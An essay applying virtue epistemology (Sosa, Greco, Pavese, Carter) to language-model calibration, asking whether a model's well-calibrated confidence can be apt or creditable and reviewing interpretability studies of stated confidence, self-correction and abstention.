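Suppose a model aims at truth. Its answer "Ethel Smyth" is then right or wrong, and can be apt in the ordinary way. But its confidence of 0.7 in that answer does not hit or miss as an arrow does, and calibration measures that confidence.

A model can have the right confidence in a correct answer that may not be apt. In his replies, Sosa discusses the requirement that a correct belief be attributed to a competence only if the competence, exercised in the same conditions, would not too easily have produced a false belief. When a calibrated model gives answers a probability of 0.7, three in ten are false. It is doubtful that the correct ones meet this requirement, even if 0.7 was exactly the right confidence.

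Lennertz (2025) defends the view that a credence is a belief about a probability, so a credence of 0.5 that a package has arrived is a belief that its arrival is 50% probable. On this view, credences can be true or false, and a sound credence would be a true belief that could be apt like any other. But we would still need to say what kind of probability the belief is about. Konek, in *Probabilistic Knowledge and Cognitive Ability*, points out that it can't be chance, because the chance that a package arrived this morning, or that a particular person composed an opera, is already either 0 or 1.

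Konek follows Sarah Moss in holding that credences can be knowledge, and adds that they are knowledge only if their accuracy is the product of ability. He measures accuracy by closeness to the truth, so an apt credence would be close to the truth because of the thinker's competence. A single credence could therefore be apt.

However, closeness comes in degrees, and it isn't obvious how close to the truth a credence has to be to count as a hit. *Credal accuracy and knowledge* (2022) notes that it has been difficult even to define a suitable measure of accuracy. Judging credences by closeness can also favour recklessness. Someone who is 99% sure of a guess that happens to be right has a credence closer to the truth than that of a careful forecaster who gave the same claim 70%.

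Another possibility is that a credence succeeds when it matches the frequency of truths among similar cases, as in the reliabilist theories of Dunn and Tang. A credence of 0.7 in a falsehood can then succeed, and it is apt if it matches the frequency because of competence. The case of the two gusts has a parallel here. Suppose that tuning raises a model's confidence in one of two possible answers from 0.7, which matched the frequency for questions of that kind, to 0.9. A user unaware of this then sets the temperature to 2.6, which brings the confidence back to 0.7. It matches the frequency again, but only because the user's change happened to cancel the effect of the tuning.

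If the similar cases are the model's actual answers, only the whole series can have a match between credence and frequency, just as only a season's shooting can have a hit rate. It is hard to see how the series could be apt, because a finished model doesn't attempt a series and, unlike Foster's forecaster, keeps no record of its earlier answers. If hypothetical cases count too, a single credence can match the frequency and so can be apt, but we again need a principled way to decide which cases are similar.

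A credence might instead succeed by matching the probability of the proposition given the available evidence. It would then be apt if it matched because the thinker responds competently to that evidence. On this view, a single credence can be apt, and we use the series only to find out whether the thinker responds competently.

One of Konek's examples is a problem for this standard. A mathematician tells Amy that her package has arrived if and only if a certain mathematical proposition is true. Her evidence settles whether the package has arrived, so the probability on that evidence is 0 or 1, but she can't tell which. An intermediate credence is reasonable for her, yet it doesn't match that probability. The same problem arises when a language model answers a mathematics question, because the question itself usually settles the answer. When it does, intermediate confidence fails the standard,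 however well the model judged its chances of being right. We could count only the evidence the model can use, but then the standard comes close to Tang's, which concerns how often a proposition is true given the thinker's ground.

These standards may correspond to different parts of Sosa's scheme. Closeness to the truth resembles accuracy, and a match with frequency or evidence resembles adroitness. Pretraining combines the two. Log loss scores each prediction against the token that came next, but a model does best over many predictions by matching the frequencies. Similarly, an archer tries to hit the target with each arrow, and her skill shows over many shots.

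On this reading, a well-judged credence of 0.7 in a claim that turns out to be false is like a good shot that the wind blew off course. A credence of 0.5 that a fair coin landed heads is adroit but never close to the truth, so it can't be apt. That seems acceptable, because someone with that credence doesn't know how the coin landed. Good calibration over a series of credences is then evidence of adroitness, but it doesn't show that any particular credence was apt.

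### One answer, reached in three ways

Suppose a user asks where a minor composer was born. The model answers "Leipzig" with a confidence of 0.9, and it is right. We can imagine three explanations:

- The training text covers her life well. Several independent biographies mention Leipzig, and so do her letters and a school register. The model's confidence depends on this kind of support, and it is right 90% of the time when it has as much.
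- The model gives every answer a confidence of 0.9, and 90% of its answers are right.
- An old encyclopedia confused her with another composer of the same name, and hundreds of web pages copied the mistake. By coincidence, both composers were born in Leipzig. The model's confidence depends on how often and how consistently the text gives an answer, and 90% of the answers with this much agreement are right.

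The confidence has the same Brier penalty, 0.01, in all three cases. The table shows whether it is apt by each standard.

| Explanation | Closeness to the truth | Match with frequency | Match with evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good independent sources | Apt | Apt | Apt |
| 0.9 for every answer | Not apt | Apt only in a weak sense | Not apt |
| Copied error that happens to be true | Not apt | Apt | Apt, with a qualification |

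The case with good sources is like an arrow that flies straight to the target. The model's confidence is high because it has the kind of support that usually goes with right answers, and it would have been lower if the composer had been more obscure.

The model that always gives 0.9 is like Littlejohn's child, who sees every dog as dangerous. Its confidence is close to the truth here only because this answer is right, and it would have given 0.9 to a wrong answer too. Its confidence fits the evidence by coincidence, because it would have been 0.9 with no biographies at all. Over all its answers, 0.9 does match how often it is right, and the match could come from a competence if training fitted that number to the model's average accuracy, though the competence would be very modest, like model B's. The answer "Leipzig" could still be apt if the model recalled it from good sources, even though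 the confidence was not apt.

The copied error is the closest parallel to the two gusts. The encyclopedia's mistake would have led the model to the wrong city, but a coincidence led it back to the right one. The model's confidence is still well judged, because answers that appear this often and this consistently are right 90% of the time. Konek describes a similar case, adapted from Zagzebski. Mary sees a man asleep in a chair and whispers to her daughter that Daddy is probably sleeping. The man is her husband's brother, but her husband is asleep in another chair, out of sight. Her high credence is reasonable, but it is close to the truth only by luck, so Konek denies that it is knowledge.

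If an apt credence is supposed to be a kind of knowledge, it has to be close to the truth because of the competence, as well as matching a frequency or the evidence. Judged only by frequency or evidence, the copied error is as good as the independent biographies. A calibration test can't distinguish the two cases, since in both the model gives 0.9 to answers that are right 90% of the time.

The qualification in the table concerns what the model could have noticed. Hundreds of pages that copy one encyclopedia provide little more evidence than the encyclopedia itself. If the network represents the fact that the pages share their wording, but the model's confidence doesn't reflect this, then 0.9 was too high for the evidence it had. If the network doesn't represent this fact, the model is like a careful reader who has no way of knowing that the sources all repeat one account.

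## Credit for success

When we say that somebody knows something, we are partly giving them credit for getting it right. Greco (2004) builds a theory of knowledge on this observation in *Knowledge as Credit for True Belief*, where a person knows something only if they believe the truth because of their own reliable abilities. Greco kept the idea in *Achieving Knowledge* (2010), which, as Nimtz (2012) explains, treats these abilities as excellences of the whole person.

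### What "because" picks out

Greco's account of "because" comes from Joel Feinberg's work on moral blame. Every event has many causes, and when we say that a house burned down because of a spark, we pick out the spark as especially important. We tend to pick out what was abnormal, so a spark can explain a fire in a kitchen but not in a welding shop, where sparks fly all day. Our choice also depends on our interests. A mechanic says that an engine is smoking because of the carburettor, since that is the part to replace, although no carburettor can produce smoke by itself.

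In one of Greco's examples, the baseball player Ken Griffey Jr. runs to the wall, leaps and catches the ball. In another, he trips, and the ball bounces off his head into his glove. Both catches count in the game, but he deserves credit only for the first, because his ability explains only that one.

Greco thinks that ability is normally an important part of the explanation of a true belief, because people who share information care a great deal about who is reliable. But an oddity can replace ability in the explanation. In an example from Bertrand Russell, a man looks at his watch and correctly believes that it is three o'clock, but the watch stopped exactly twelve hours earlier. Any explanation of why he is right has to mention that coincidence. Some oddities don't undermine credit, such as an unusual noise that makes someone turn their head and see something they would have missed. Greco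 suggests that an oddity undermines credit when, even given the person's evidence, it is luck that their belief is true. The model that got the composer's birthplace right from a copied mistake was lucky in this way.

Greco also uses the theory to explain why we don't know that a lottery ticket will lose. Suppose one person drops a rubbish bag down a chute and believes it is now in the basement, while another believes that their lottery ticket, which has a one in ten million chance of winning, will lose. Both reason well and both are right, but many people would say that only the person with the rubbish bag knows. Greco argues that chance is part of the idea of a lottery, so it is the salient part of why the ticket holder is right. Someone who reads in a newspaper that the ticket lost does know it, although newspapers make mistakes too.

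A language model could be perfectly calibrated about lottery tickets, giving each a 0.9999999 probability of losing, and still not know that any particular ticket will lose. When it correctly predicts that a ticket will lose, it is right by chance, but it judged the odds correctly because it took account of how the lottery works. A model can therefore deserve credit for its confidence in an answer without deserving credit for getting the answer right.

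### Truetemp

Greco requires that the knower be reliable, and not just the method, because someone might hit on a good method by accident or trust good evidence on a whim. In his later work, this becomes the requirement that an ability be integrated into the person's cognitive character, the stable set of abilities and habits with which they form beliefs, which rules out strange and fleeting processes. Palermos says Greco was the first to discuss cognitive integration in epistemology, though only in passing.

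Mason's *Agent-Awareness in Reflective Knowledge* describes a good test case from the philosopher Keith Lehrer. Mr Truetemp has a device in his head that reliably gives him true beliefs about the temperature, but he is unaware of it. Lehrer thinks Mr Truetemp has information but not knowledge, because he has no idea that his beliefs come from a reliable source.

Greco's requirement leads to the same verdict for a different reason. The device is reliable, but it isn't yet part of how Truetemp thinks. If he lived with it for years, noticed when it conflicted with his shivering and learned when to ignore it, it would become more like one of his senses. Greco also requires some awareness of one's own reliability, but a trained tendency to form beliefs in some ways and not others is enough, even if the person has no opinion about how their beliefs arise.

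Neither Greco nor Lehrer applies this to language models, but we can. A separate module that corrects a model's confidence after the network has run is much like Truetemp's device. A base model's calibration differs because the same training produced it and everything else the model can do, so there was no earlier model into which anyone could have implanted it.

Integration also requires that a model's confidence affect the rest of what it does, and the evidence on this is mixed. The experiments in which models used an internal confidence signal to decide when to decline a question suggest some integration. But the finding that models hardly use their internal information about accuracy when they state their confidence suggests that this information and their stated confidence are poorly connected.

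### Asking a stranger the way

Jennifer Lackey raised the best-known objection to Greco's theory in *Why we don't deserve credit for everything we know* (2007). In her example, Morris arrives at the station in Chicago and asks the first adult he sees how to get to the Sears Tower. The passer-by, who knows the city extremely well, tells him that it is two blocks east, and Morris believes it. He now knows where the tower is, but his belief is true almost entirely because of the passer-by.

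In *The Cake Theory of Credit*, Hirvelä and Lasonen-Aarnio set out a dilemma. If a person's ability must be the most important part of the explanation, Morris doesn't know where the tower is. If it only has to be some part of the explanation, Morris knows, but so does the man with the stopped watch, since he used his eyes and his ability to tell the time.

In the first of two replies, in 2012, Greco accepted that the dilemma was serious and stopped trying to measure how much the ability contributes. Instead, he required the ability to contribute to reaching the truth in a way that would regularly serve people's needs for information. Morris seems to meet this condition, because people who can pick a likely informant and follow directions regularly find their way. The man with the watch fails, because nobody can rely on watches stopping exactly twelve hours before they look at them.

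Greco's other reply, from 2018, is that Morris and the passer-by succeed together. A person can know something by taking part competently in a joint effort, and the credit then belongs to the pair. Greco holds that a joint effort requires an intention to act together and some shared plans. Hirvelä and Lasonen-Aarnio object that people can help us to know things without any shared intention. In their example, a parent secretly blocks websites with conspiracy theories about the origin of Covid-19, so that a curious child finds only reliable ones. The child comes to know something largely thanks to the parent, but they are not doing anything together.

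Hirvelä and Lasonen-Aarnio think the underlying mistake is to treat credit as a fixed quantity, so that more for one person means less for everyone else. They imagine two hikers who separately come across a man with methanol poisoning. Alcohol works as an antidote, and each hiker gives him the little they have. Neither dose would have been enough alone. Each hiker deserves as much credit as if they had given the full dose alone. If so, the passer-by's contribution need not reduce Morris's credit at all.

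### Knowledge from other people's writing

Language models raise Lackey's problem in an extreme form. Nearly all of a base model's information about operas or battles comes from people who wrote about them. Greco's idea of joint effort doesn't fit this case well, because those people were writing for other readers and didn't plan anything with a model.

Sosa allows looser groups to share credit for a success. Hirvelä and Lasonen-Aarnio report his view that we can learn from manuscripts by people long dead, and that the reader's partial credit may be enough for animal knowledge. But they point out that, if credit spreads this easily, locals who innocently direct a bomber to a station would share the credit for the bombing.

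Greco's 2012 reply is more promising for models, since it requires only that the model's ability contribute dependably to true answers. Morris's ability does this partly because he would not have asked a toddler and would have doubted directions to a tower in the lake. A base model does not choose its texts, but it can give more weight to some claims than to others, and it does this well if it is more confident in true answers than in false ones. If its answers just follow what people write most often, they will be dependable only where most writers are right.

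The objection is weaker when applied to confidence. People wrote that Ethel Smyth composed *The Wreckers*, and the model got the name from them. But none of them wrote that this model would have a 70% chance of getting the name right. In an opinion poll, respondents supply the answers, and the pollster collects and weighs them to produce a percentage. Similarly, the model's degree of confidence depends on what people wrote, but they didn't supply it.

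### Four candidates

Suppose a tuned model answers "Ethel Smyth", and the network gives this answer a probability of 0.9. An engineer has fitted a correction that turns every 0.9 into 0.7, and answers that end up at 0.7 are right 70% of the time. Credit for this well-calibrated answer could go to at least four parties.

The developers, the training text and the correction stay the same from one question to the next, but the model's processing changes, so that processing explains why the model gives a high probability to one answer and a low one to another. Greco's point about default salience also supports crediting the model, because users mostly want to know whether it is a dependable source.

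Another candidate for the credit is the model's developers, who chose the text, the loss and the kind of tuning. Tuned models are often overconfident, so when one is well calibrated without any correction, the unusual factor is how its developers trained it. Their choices are also what one would change to get a better model. But a pupil can deserve credit even when a good teacher does too, so this argument doesn't show that the model deserves none.

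The people who wrote the training text, or the people they relied on, found out who composed the opera. The model had no contact with the score or with anyone who knew Smyth, and if the writers had all named someone else, the model would have named that person too. The writers have a very strong claim to credit for the name, but a weaker claim to credit for the model's 0.7 confidence.

When an engineer relabels the confidence of an overconfident model, its Brier score improves only because its calibration error falls. Its resolution, which measures discrimination, stays the same. So the engineer deserves credit for the better calibration, and the model for the discrimination.

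This tidy division is unusual. Hirvelä and Lasonen-Aarnio note that philosophers of science doubt whether different causes can generally be compared on a common scale. The Brier score provides such a scale for the engineer and the model, but it can't measure how much of an answer is due to its authors and how much to the developers, since both were needed to produce it.

On Greco's account, we should expect the credit to move when the question changes:

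| Question | Where the explanation points |
|---|---|
| Why did the model name Smyth and not another composer? | The authors, and the model's recall |
| Why is this model well calibrated before any correction, when similar models are overconfident? | The developers |
| Why was it less sure of this answer than of one about Verdi? | The model |
| Why did the user see 0.7 and not 0.9? | The engineer |

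Greco illustrates such shifts with a gambler who tells his wife that he knew his horse would win. She replies that he knew no such thing and nearly lost the rent money. Greco sides with the wife, but thinks the gambler's claim might be true when he is talking to other gamblers. They all take luck for granted, so his skill at judging horses stands out. In the same way, researchers comparing two models might credit one with knowing more about opera, while a user who needs to be sure of a single answer, given with 0.7 confidence, might say that the model didn't know and happened to be right.

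Greco accepts that whether someone knows can depend on the context in which we ask, and according to *Review of Achieving Knowledge*, he extends this to moral praise and blame. Hirvelä and Lasonen-Aarnio find the extension hard to accept, because whether someone deserves praise for keeping a promise should not depend on who is explaining it. They suggest instead that a success is creditable to someone when the dispositions they showed are robustly connected to success of that kind, and this connection explains the success.

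Several parties could pass this test at once, and the test makes credit depend on evidence we can gather. A model that stays calibrated on new subjects and wordings deserves more credit for its well-judged confidence than one that loses its calibration when we rephrase the question. Given the evidence on how changes in wording and prompt affect calibration, many current models would deserve only modest credit.

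### The thermometer objection

An accurate thermometer is also well calibrated, and nobody gives it credit for that. The deflationist can say that a language model is a more complicated instrument of the same kind.

But a thermometer is calibrated in a different sense, because its readings match the temperature and it gives no probabilities. A closer comparison is a thermometer that also displays the chance that its reading is correct to within half a degree. If it always displayed 95%, and 95% of its readings were that accurate, it would be like model B, which gave every answer the same confidence.

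Most models do better than this, because they are more confident in answers that are more likely to be right. But we could build a thermometer that reported lower confidence when its battery was weak or its sensor was wet, and we would still not praise it.

A manufacturer sets a thermometer's scale, whereas a model learns its probabilities through a long process of prediction and correction. But Butlin and Viebahn imagine a thermometer that recalibrates itself after enough complaints, and it also improves through feedback. A model's confidence can guide what it does next, such as looking up a document, but so can a thermostat's reading. Models have these features to a much greater degree than any household instrument, but it isn't obvious that having more of them is ever enough to deserve credit.

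The reply depends on what we mean by credit. *Two problems of easy credit* (2009) answers Lackey by distinguishing two senses of credit, praiseworthiness and attributability. Morris deserves no praise for learning where the tower is, but his true belief can still be attributable to him. Likewise, a correct reading is attributable to an accurate thermometer in a way that it isn't to a broken one that happens to be right. If we mean only attributability, the thermometer earns credit and the objection fails, but the claim that a model deserves credit is then much weaker than it seemed.

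Sosa (2026), in *La epistemología*, similarly distinguishes credit in a broadly causal sense from credit that involves real moral or other value. A brilliant shot is to an archer's credit as archery even if it was reckless because a toddler was wandering near the target. Sosa thinks knowledge involves the causal kind of credit. He argues that truth has no value in itself and that many truths are worthless. His clearest example is the thought "I am thinking", which can't be wrong and so has the highest possible standing as knowledge, but is no intellectual accomplishment.

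Sosa also describes a social kind of credit, the respect we grant people for what they do, beyond the basic respect we owe every rational being. A model can earn something like a good reputation, but this kind of credit is hard to apply to models because it is unclear whether we owe them that basic respect.

Sosa uses "control" for the probability that an attempt would succeed, given the agent's skill, condition and circumstances. A die that lands on six manifests a disposition of only about 0.17, and a coin that lands heads one of 0.5. Competence requires enough control, and an archer deserves causal credit for a success only if it was probable enough. So if a model gives a well-calibrated probability of 0.1 to an answer that turns out to be right, it deserves no credit for the answer. It might still deserve credit for assigning the 0.1, if it dependably recognises the questions that it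 will probably get wrong.

Hirvelä and Lasonen-Aarnio doubt that credit depends on the probability of success. A chess player is more likely to beat a weak opponent than a strong one but deserves no less credit for beating the strong one. A uranium atom is extremely unlikely to decay in the next hour, but if it does, the decay is entirely due to the atom's own disposition. On this view, a model could deserve credit for a right answer to a very hard question even if it usually gets such questions wrong, as long as its ability explains this success.

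### Success without credit

Sosa often treats "apt" and "creditable" as equivalent. Pavese (2024), in *Knowledge, skills, and creditability*, argues that they are not always equivalent, because competences differ in ways that matter for credit. Skills are learned, and people exercise them actively. Habits are learned too, but the environment can trigger them automatically. Instincts are innate and automatic.

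An opera singer deserves credit for a beautiful performance, but a zebra finch does not, because its song is instinctive. Pavese quotes Fred Dretske, who says that when we blink to avoid an injury, Mother Nature gets the credit for this clever arrangement. Crediting the person with intelligence, he says, would be like crediting a sprinkler system with intelligence for putting out a fire.

Pavese concludes that a success is fully creditable only if it results from actively exercising a competence that one has acquired. There are two parts to this:

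- **Historical credit** is for acquiring the competence. Two pianists who have practised equally hard deserve the same historical credit.
- **Exercise credit** is for using it. If one of the pianists plays better at the concert, that pianist deserves more credit for the performance.

Some neurological patients can cross themselves when they enter a church but not when somebody asks them to. They keep some credit for having formed the habit, but the movement is a response to the church rather than something they initiate.

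Pavese does not discuss language models, and it is hard to classify their calibration. If pretraining is like evolution, calibration is an instinct, and the developers take the place of Mother Nature. If pretraining is like learning, calibration is at least a habit. Learning seems the better comparison in one respect, because training adjusts the same network through feedback on its own predictions, while evolution acts on generations of different animals. But Pavese gives people historical credit because they put time and effort into learning, and a network in training neither chooses to practise nor makes an effort in any ordinary sense. Most of the historical credit would therefore go to the developers.

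Exercise credit is also doubtful, because a model answers when a prompt arrives, as the patient moves when the church appears. The best evidence for something closer to skill would be sensitivity to goals, because habits tend to persist when a person's goals change. We could test for this by giving a model a marking scheme that penalises wrong answers, like the one Kalai and colleagues suggest, and checking whether it declines questions when it is too unsure to gain by answering. If we then changed the penalty, a model with real control over its confidence would change how sure it had to be before answering, while one that had only learned to decline a certain type of question would not.

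Pavese also raises the possibility of knowledge by instinct alone. In the example, a society has changed so little over many generations that its members learn from others by instinct. They automatically form true beliefs from what others tell them and rely on these beliefs when they reason and act. Pavese thinks it would be hard to rule out that they know things, but their knowledge would not be creditable to them in the way that skilled knowledge is. They are perhaps the closest human parallel to a model that gets its facts from people's writing.

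Virtue epistemologists could give knowledge produced by instinct alone a lesser kind of credit, but it would then be hard to explain why that knowledge is better than a lucky true belief. Linda Zagzebski observes that a good cup of coffee is no better for having come from a reliable machine, and Sosa's answer to this problem depends on the special credit we give to skilled action. Pavese prefers to deny that instinct alone can produce knowledge.

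If Pavese is right, a model whose calibration is like an instinct could give apt answers without knowing anything. Someone who thinks instinctive knowledge is possible can instead say that the model knows and deserves no credit for it, but must then give up Greco's claim that credit is part of what knowledge is. Nimtz argues that a theory of knowledge can handle the familiar problem cases equally well without mentioning virtues, by requiring that a belief be true because of something else, such as a reliable process. On such a theory, the fact that a thermometer deserves no credit would be no reason to deny that a model has knowledge, and the dispute would be about whether the model has beliefs.

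## Reflective competence: knowing how reliable one is

A model that answers by something like instinct might still be able to tell when its instincts are reliable. Sosa treats this ability as a separate achievement. He calls the basic grade of knowledge animal knowledge, which is apt belief. Reflective knowledge also requires the believer to competently recognise that the belief is apt.

### Choosing one's shots

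Sosa's huntress Diana chooses which shots to take, unlike an archer in a competition, so we can assess her choices as well as her aim. In one version of the story, she has drunk a lot of wine and sees a rabbit running through fog at twilight. She thinks she has little chance of hitting it, but she shoots anyway and hits it through skill, so the shot is apt even though she misjudged her chances.

In a review of Sosa's *Judgment and Agency*, Neta (2015) distinguishes two ways to do better than this. A shot is reflectively apt if it is apt and the archer also aptly represents it as apt. It is fully apt if its aptness results from the competence she used in choosing to take it. Suppose Diana correctly sees that a deer is within her range but shoots only because a friend dares her to. Her shot is reflectively apt but not fully apt, because her assessment played no part in her decision to shoot.

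Sosa applies this to thinking. When we guess, we try to get the answer right, and when we judge, we try to get it right aptly, which involves assessing the risk of error. Carter, in *Sosa on Knowledge, Judgment and Guessing*, illustrates the difference with basketball. A player who throws from the halfway line with plenty of time left deserves criticism even if the ball goes in. A player who shoots from just inside his reliable range, without knowing where that range ends, makes an apt shot. But it is not fully apt, because he could easily have taken the same shot from too far away.

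### The eye exam

Sosa's most useful example for thinking about language models is an eye test. A patient reads a chart whose letters get smaller line by line. At some point he is no longer sure whether a letter is an E or an F, but he keeps going until the technician stops him. Without knowing it, he gets every letter right, year after year, on a line where he thinks he is guessing.

Sosa holds that the patient has a low grade of knowledge. The patient is trying to name the letters correctly, and he succeeds because of his eyesight, not by luck. Sosa calls this "subcredal" animal knowledge because it ranks below knowledge that involves belief. More confidence would not improve it, since a therapist could make him more confident without giving him better grounds. To improve it, he needs confirmation that he is still reliable when the letters get smaller.

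Carter thinks the patient does not know the letters at all, and compares him with chicken-sexers, who can reliably tell male chicks from female ones without being able to say how. One chicken-sexer believes her verdicts, and both philosophers grant her animal knowledge. Another is just as reliable but sincerely says she is guessing. According to Carter, guessing is a bolder way of aiming at the truth than believing, because it tolerates more possibilities of error than knowledge can. Someone who regards herself as guessing therefore has a reason to doubt her answer, and this reason defeats her claim to knowledge even though her answers are reliable. The eye patient is in the same position, unless the technician tells him his record and he begins to believe what he reads.

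The dispute depends on the difference between having no view of one's reliability and having a mistaken one. The basketball player has no view, so he sees no reason to doubt his shot, while Diana thinks her chances are poor. Carter treats the patient as being like Diana. Sosa says only that the patient does not recognise his competence as reliable enough, which would also be true of someone with no opinion on the matter. Both philosophers accept that the patient's answers are apt, but they disagree over whether an apt answer counts as knowledge when the person giving it doubts it.

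### When a model's probabilities and words disagree

Neither philosopher applies the case to language models, so the verdicts here extend their views. The model most like the patient would give "Ethel Smyth" a token probability of 0.95 and be right 95% of the time when it gives that probability, but say, when asked, that it was only 30% sure. Sosa could grant it subcredal animal knowledge. Carter would say that the doubt defeats the knowledge, but only if the "30%" expresses a doubt that the model has, which we can't take for granted as we can with the patient.

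Tuned models more often overstate their confidence. Suppose a model's token probabilities are calibrated but it says "95% sure" about everything. When an answer has a token probability of 0.95, Sosa could again grant animal knowledge, but not reflective knowledge, because the model would have said the same about an answer that was probably wrong. Carter's objection does not apply, because this model expresses no doubt. So Carter's view seems to rank the overconfident model above the modest one, although they give the same answer for the same reasons. Carter could avoid this by appealing to doubts that someone ought to have, which some philosophers think can also defeat knowledge. But a well-calibrated token probability of 0.95 is no reason for doubt, so such doubts would count against the overconfident model's unreliable answers but not its reliable ones.

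In the reverse case, the token probabilities are miscalibrated and the stated confidence is accurate. Training might have taught a model to give its best answer nearly every time, with a token probability of 0.99, while still stating 70% confidence in answers that are right 70% of the time. If the 0.99 measures only how strongly the model tends to give that answer, this is no worse than an archer releasing every arrow with the same firm hand. The model has the self-knowledge that the eye patient lacks. When it states 95% confidence and is right, its answer could be reflectively apt. When it states 30% confidence and is right, Sosa would probably deny it knowledge because the success was too unlikely, and Carter because of the model's doubt.

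If the model answered every question and rated its answers afterwards, even the correct answers it rated at 95% would not be fully apt. The model would be like a huntress who shoots at every target and then judges very accurately which shots were good.

### Part of the answer, or an assessment of it?

These verdicts treat a token probability as a feature of the answer and a stated confidence as an opinion about the answer. Sosa's account of degrees of belief supports the claim about token probabilities. As Neta explains it, our information-processing systems produce "attractions to judge", which we do not choose and which vary in strength. An attraction that is strong enough for judgement in a given context is a belief. A token probability of 0.7 looks like an attraction of moderate strength. If so, calibration means that a model's attractions are in proportion to its chances of being right.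 That would be a first-order competence, and even perfect calibration would not give the model any reflective competence.

Alternatively, 0.7 could be the model's estimate of the probability that its answer is right. Calibration would then be a separate, second-order competence, which a model could have while getting most questions wrong. But the estimate has to be about the particular answer. Model B gives every answer 0.75, which matches its average accuracy but doesn't distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. Similarly, if Diana knew only that she hits three animals in four, she would have no reason to prefer one shot to another. Reflective competence therefore requires discrimination as well as calibration.

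If a credence is a belief about a probability, the 0.7 can be read in a third way, as part of the claim that Smyth probably composed the opera. The model could be apt in making that claim without assessing itself, and reflective competence would then require some grasp of how reliable its 0.7s are. The wording of the question may matter here, since "How likely is it that Smyth composed this?" is about the opera and "How likely is it that your answer is right?" is about the model's answer, though both call for the same number.

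Neuroscientists draw a related distinction between first-order and second-order systems. In a first-order system, the signal that selects a response also supplies the confidence in it, while in a second-order system the confidence comes from a partly separate evaluation. Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, point out that a purely first-order model that always gives its most probable answer could never conclude that it was wrong, because that answer is by definition the one it favours most. A model's stated confidence could still be first-order if the model simply put its token probability into words, and we can find out whether it does only by experiment.

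### What stated confidence draws on

*Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) found an early sign that models register the limits of their own knowledge. It used sparse autoencoders, small networks that break down a model's internal activity into separate features, to find directions in this activity that indicate whether the model recognises an athlete or a film as something it can recall facts about. Altering these directions changed whether the chat model refused to answer. The autoencoders had been trained on the base model, so tuning seems to have repurposed an existing mechanism.

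*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* examined ratings of confidence in particular answers. The main model was Gemma 3, with 27 billion weights, made by Google DeepMind, which also employs the researchers. It answered trivia questions and then picked one of several confidence classes. The researchers concentrated on the line break immediately after the answer, where the model can't yet see that anyone is going to ask for a rating. They intervened in four ways:

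- **Steering.** They calculated the average difference in activity between high-confidence and low-confidence answers and added it at the line break. This raised the model's ratings, and subtracting it lowered them. The same change at the next token had no effect.
- **Restoring.** They scrambled the model's information about its answer, which reduced its ratings to the lowest class. Putting back the original activity at the line break alone partly restored them.
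- **Swapping.** They replaced the activity after a high-confidence answer with activity from a low-confidence one, and the rating fell. Swaps between answers with similar ratings had much less effect, so the activity was not just a record of the answer's content.
- **Blocking.** They stopped the model from looking back at the question and answer when it wrote its rating. About 10% of ratings changed, no more than in a control test. When they stopped the line break from reading the answer, about 20% changed.

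These results are evidence that a model stores its confidence and retrieves it when asked. The stored confidence also reflects more than token probability. Six measures based on token probability together explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence, whereas the model's activity after the answer explained 38%. Intervening at the position that produces the answer's first token did not affect the confidence ratings. The main pattern also appeared in a smaller Qwen model and, with some differences, in a reasoning model.

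Kumaran and colleagues then tested whether Gemma could catch its own mistakes. They showed it each of its answers to about 7,200 trivia questions, 75.5% of which it had answered correctly, and asked whether the answer was right. Gemma confirmed 98% of its correct answers but also 68% of its wrong ones. A second attempt raised its accuracy to 79.2%.

Among the wrong answers, token probability did not predict which ones the model would reject (AUROC 0.48, no better than chance), but the confidence the model had stated earlier did (0.74). A probe of the model's activity after the answer predicted this better still. The probe was also the only one of the three to predict which errors the model would succeed in correcting, though only weakly (0.61).

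This is good evidence against the purely first-order account. It is weaker evidence of reflective competence in Sosa's sense, because the neuroscientists' use of "second-order" is less demanding. Kumaran and colleagues compare the evaluation to recognition, as when someone can't recall a name but sees that the one they came up with is wrong. This requires a second look at the question, but no opinion about one's own reliability. A model can likewise detect that "Edward Elgar" is a poor answer to "Who composed *The Wreckers*?" without assessing its own reliability. Sosa's patient, by contrast, needs to know that his eyes are good enough for that line.

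The features for known and unknown names come closer to what Sosa wants because they concern what the model can recall. So do the 2022 tests in which models learned to predict from the question alone whether they would answer correctly.

### How well models tell their good answers from their bad ones

Psychologists call this ability metacognitive sensitivity, and AUROC is the usual measure of it. *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (2026) collected stated confidence from 33 leading models on 1,500 multiple-choice questions. One model scored 0.71 overall, but 0.89 on applied subjects and 0.49 on natural science, where its confidence was about as good as chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. By Sosa's standards, this model might have reflective competence in applied subjects but not in natural science.

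A medical test gave a similarly wide range. *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026) reports 0.92 for GPT-5, 0.87 for GPT-4.1 nano, 0.79 for GPT-4.1 mini and 0.64 for GPT-5 nano. Each model answered only 108 questions of the relevant kind, so the exact order means little. The researchers also tested GPT-5.5 but gave no figure for it, apparently because it made too few mistakes to compare with its correct answers.

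More accurate models are not always better at distinguishing their right answers from their wrong ones. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (2026) divides the information that confidence carries about correctness by the total uncertainty about correctness. The result ranges from 0, when confidence carries no information about which answers are right, to 1, when it separates right answers from wrong ones perfectly. In the earlier example, model B would score 0, while models A and C would both score about 0.11 because C's inflated numbers carry the same information as A's. Among the real models, the least accurate one's confidence carried the most information about its correctness.

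Training can improve this ability. The models in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) were initially weak at telling which of their answers were right, with an AUROC of 0.60 in one case. After training, they all reached about 0.75. The training used only yes-or-no answers about what the models knew, but their graded confidence improved too.

### Declining to answer

Letting a model decline questions is the nearest thing to a test of full aptness, because the model can choose which ones to answer. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* gave models 1,000 multiple-choice questions, first without and then with the option of declining. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, got 63.7% right when it had to answer. Given the choice, it declined 56.6% of the questions and got 69.1% of the rest right.

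The researchers checked whether question difficulty, topic, or the ease of retrieving relevant documents, rather than confidence, explained the model's decisions about whether to abstain. Confidence, measured before the model had the option of abstaining, had an effect about ten times as large as any of these factors. Stated confidence and token probability each helped predict abstention after controlling for the other, although stated confidence was worse at predicting whether an answer was right.

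To test for causation, the researchers steered the confidence signal inside Gemma. Gemma declined 66.5% of questions at the strongest low-confidence setting and 7.0% at the strongest high-confidence setting. About two-thirds of this effect came from confidence moving between the answers and the option to decline. Most of the rest came from a change in how readily Gemma declined at a given level of confidence.

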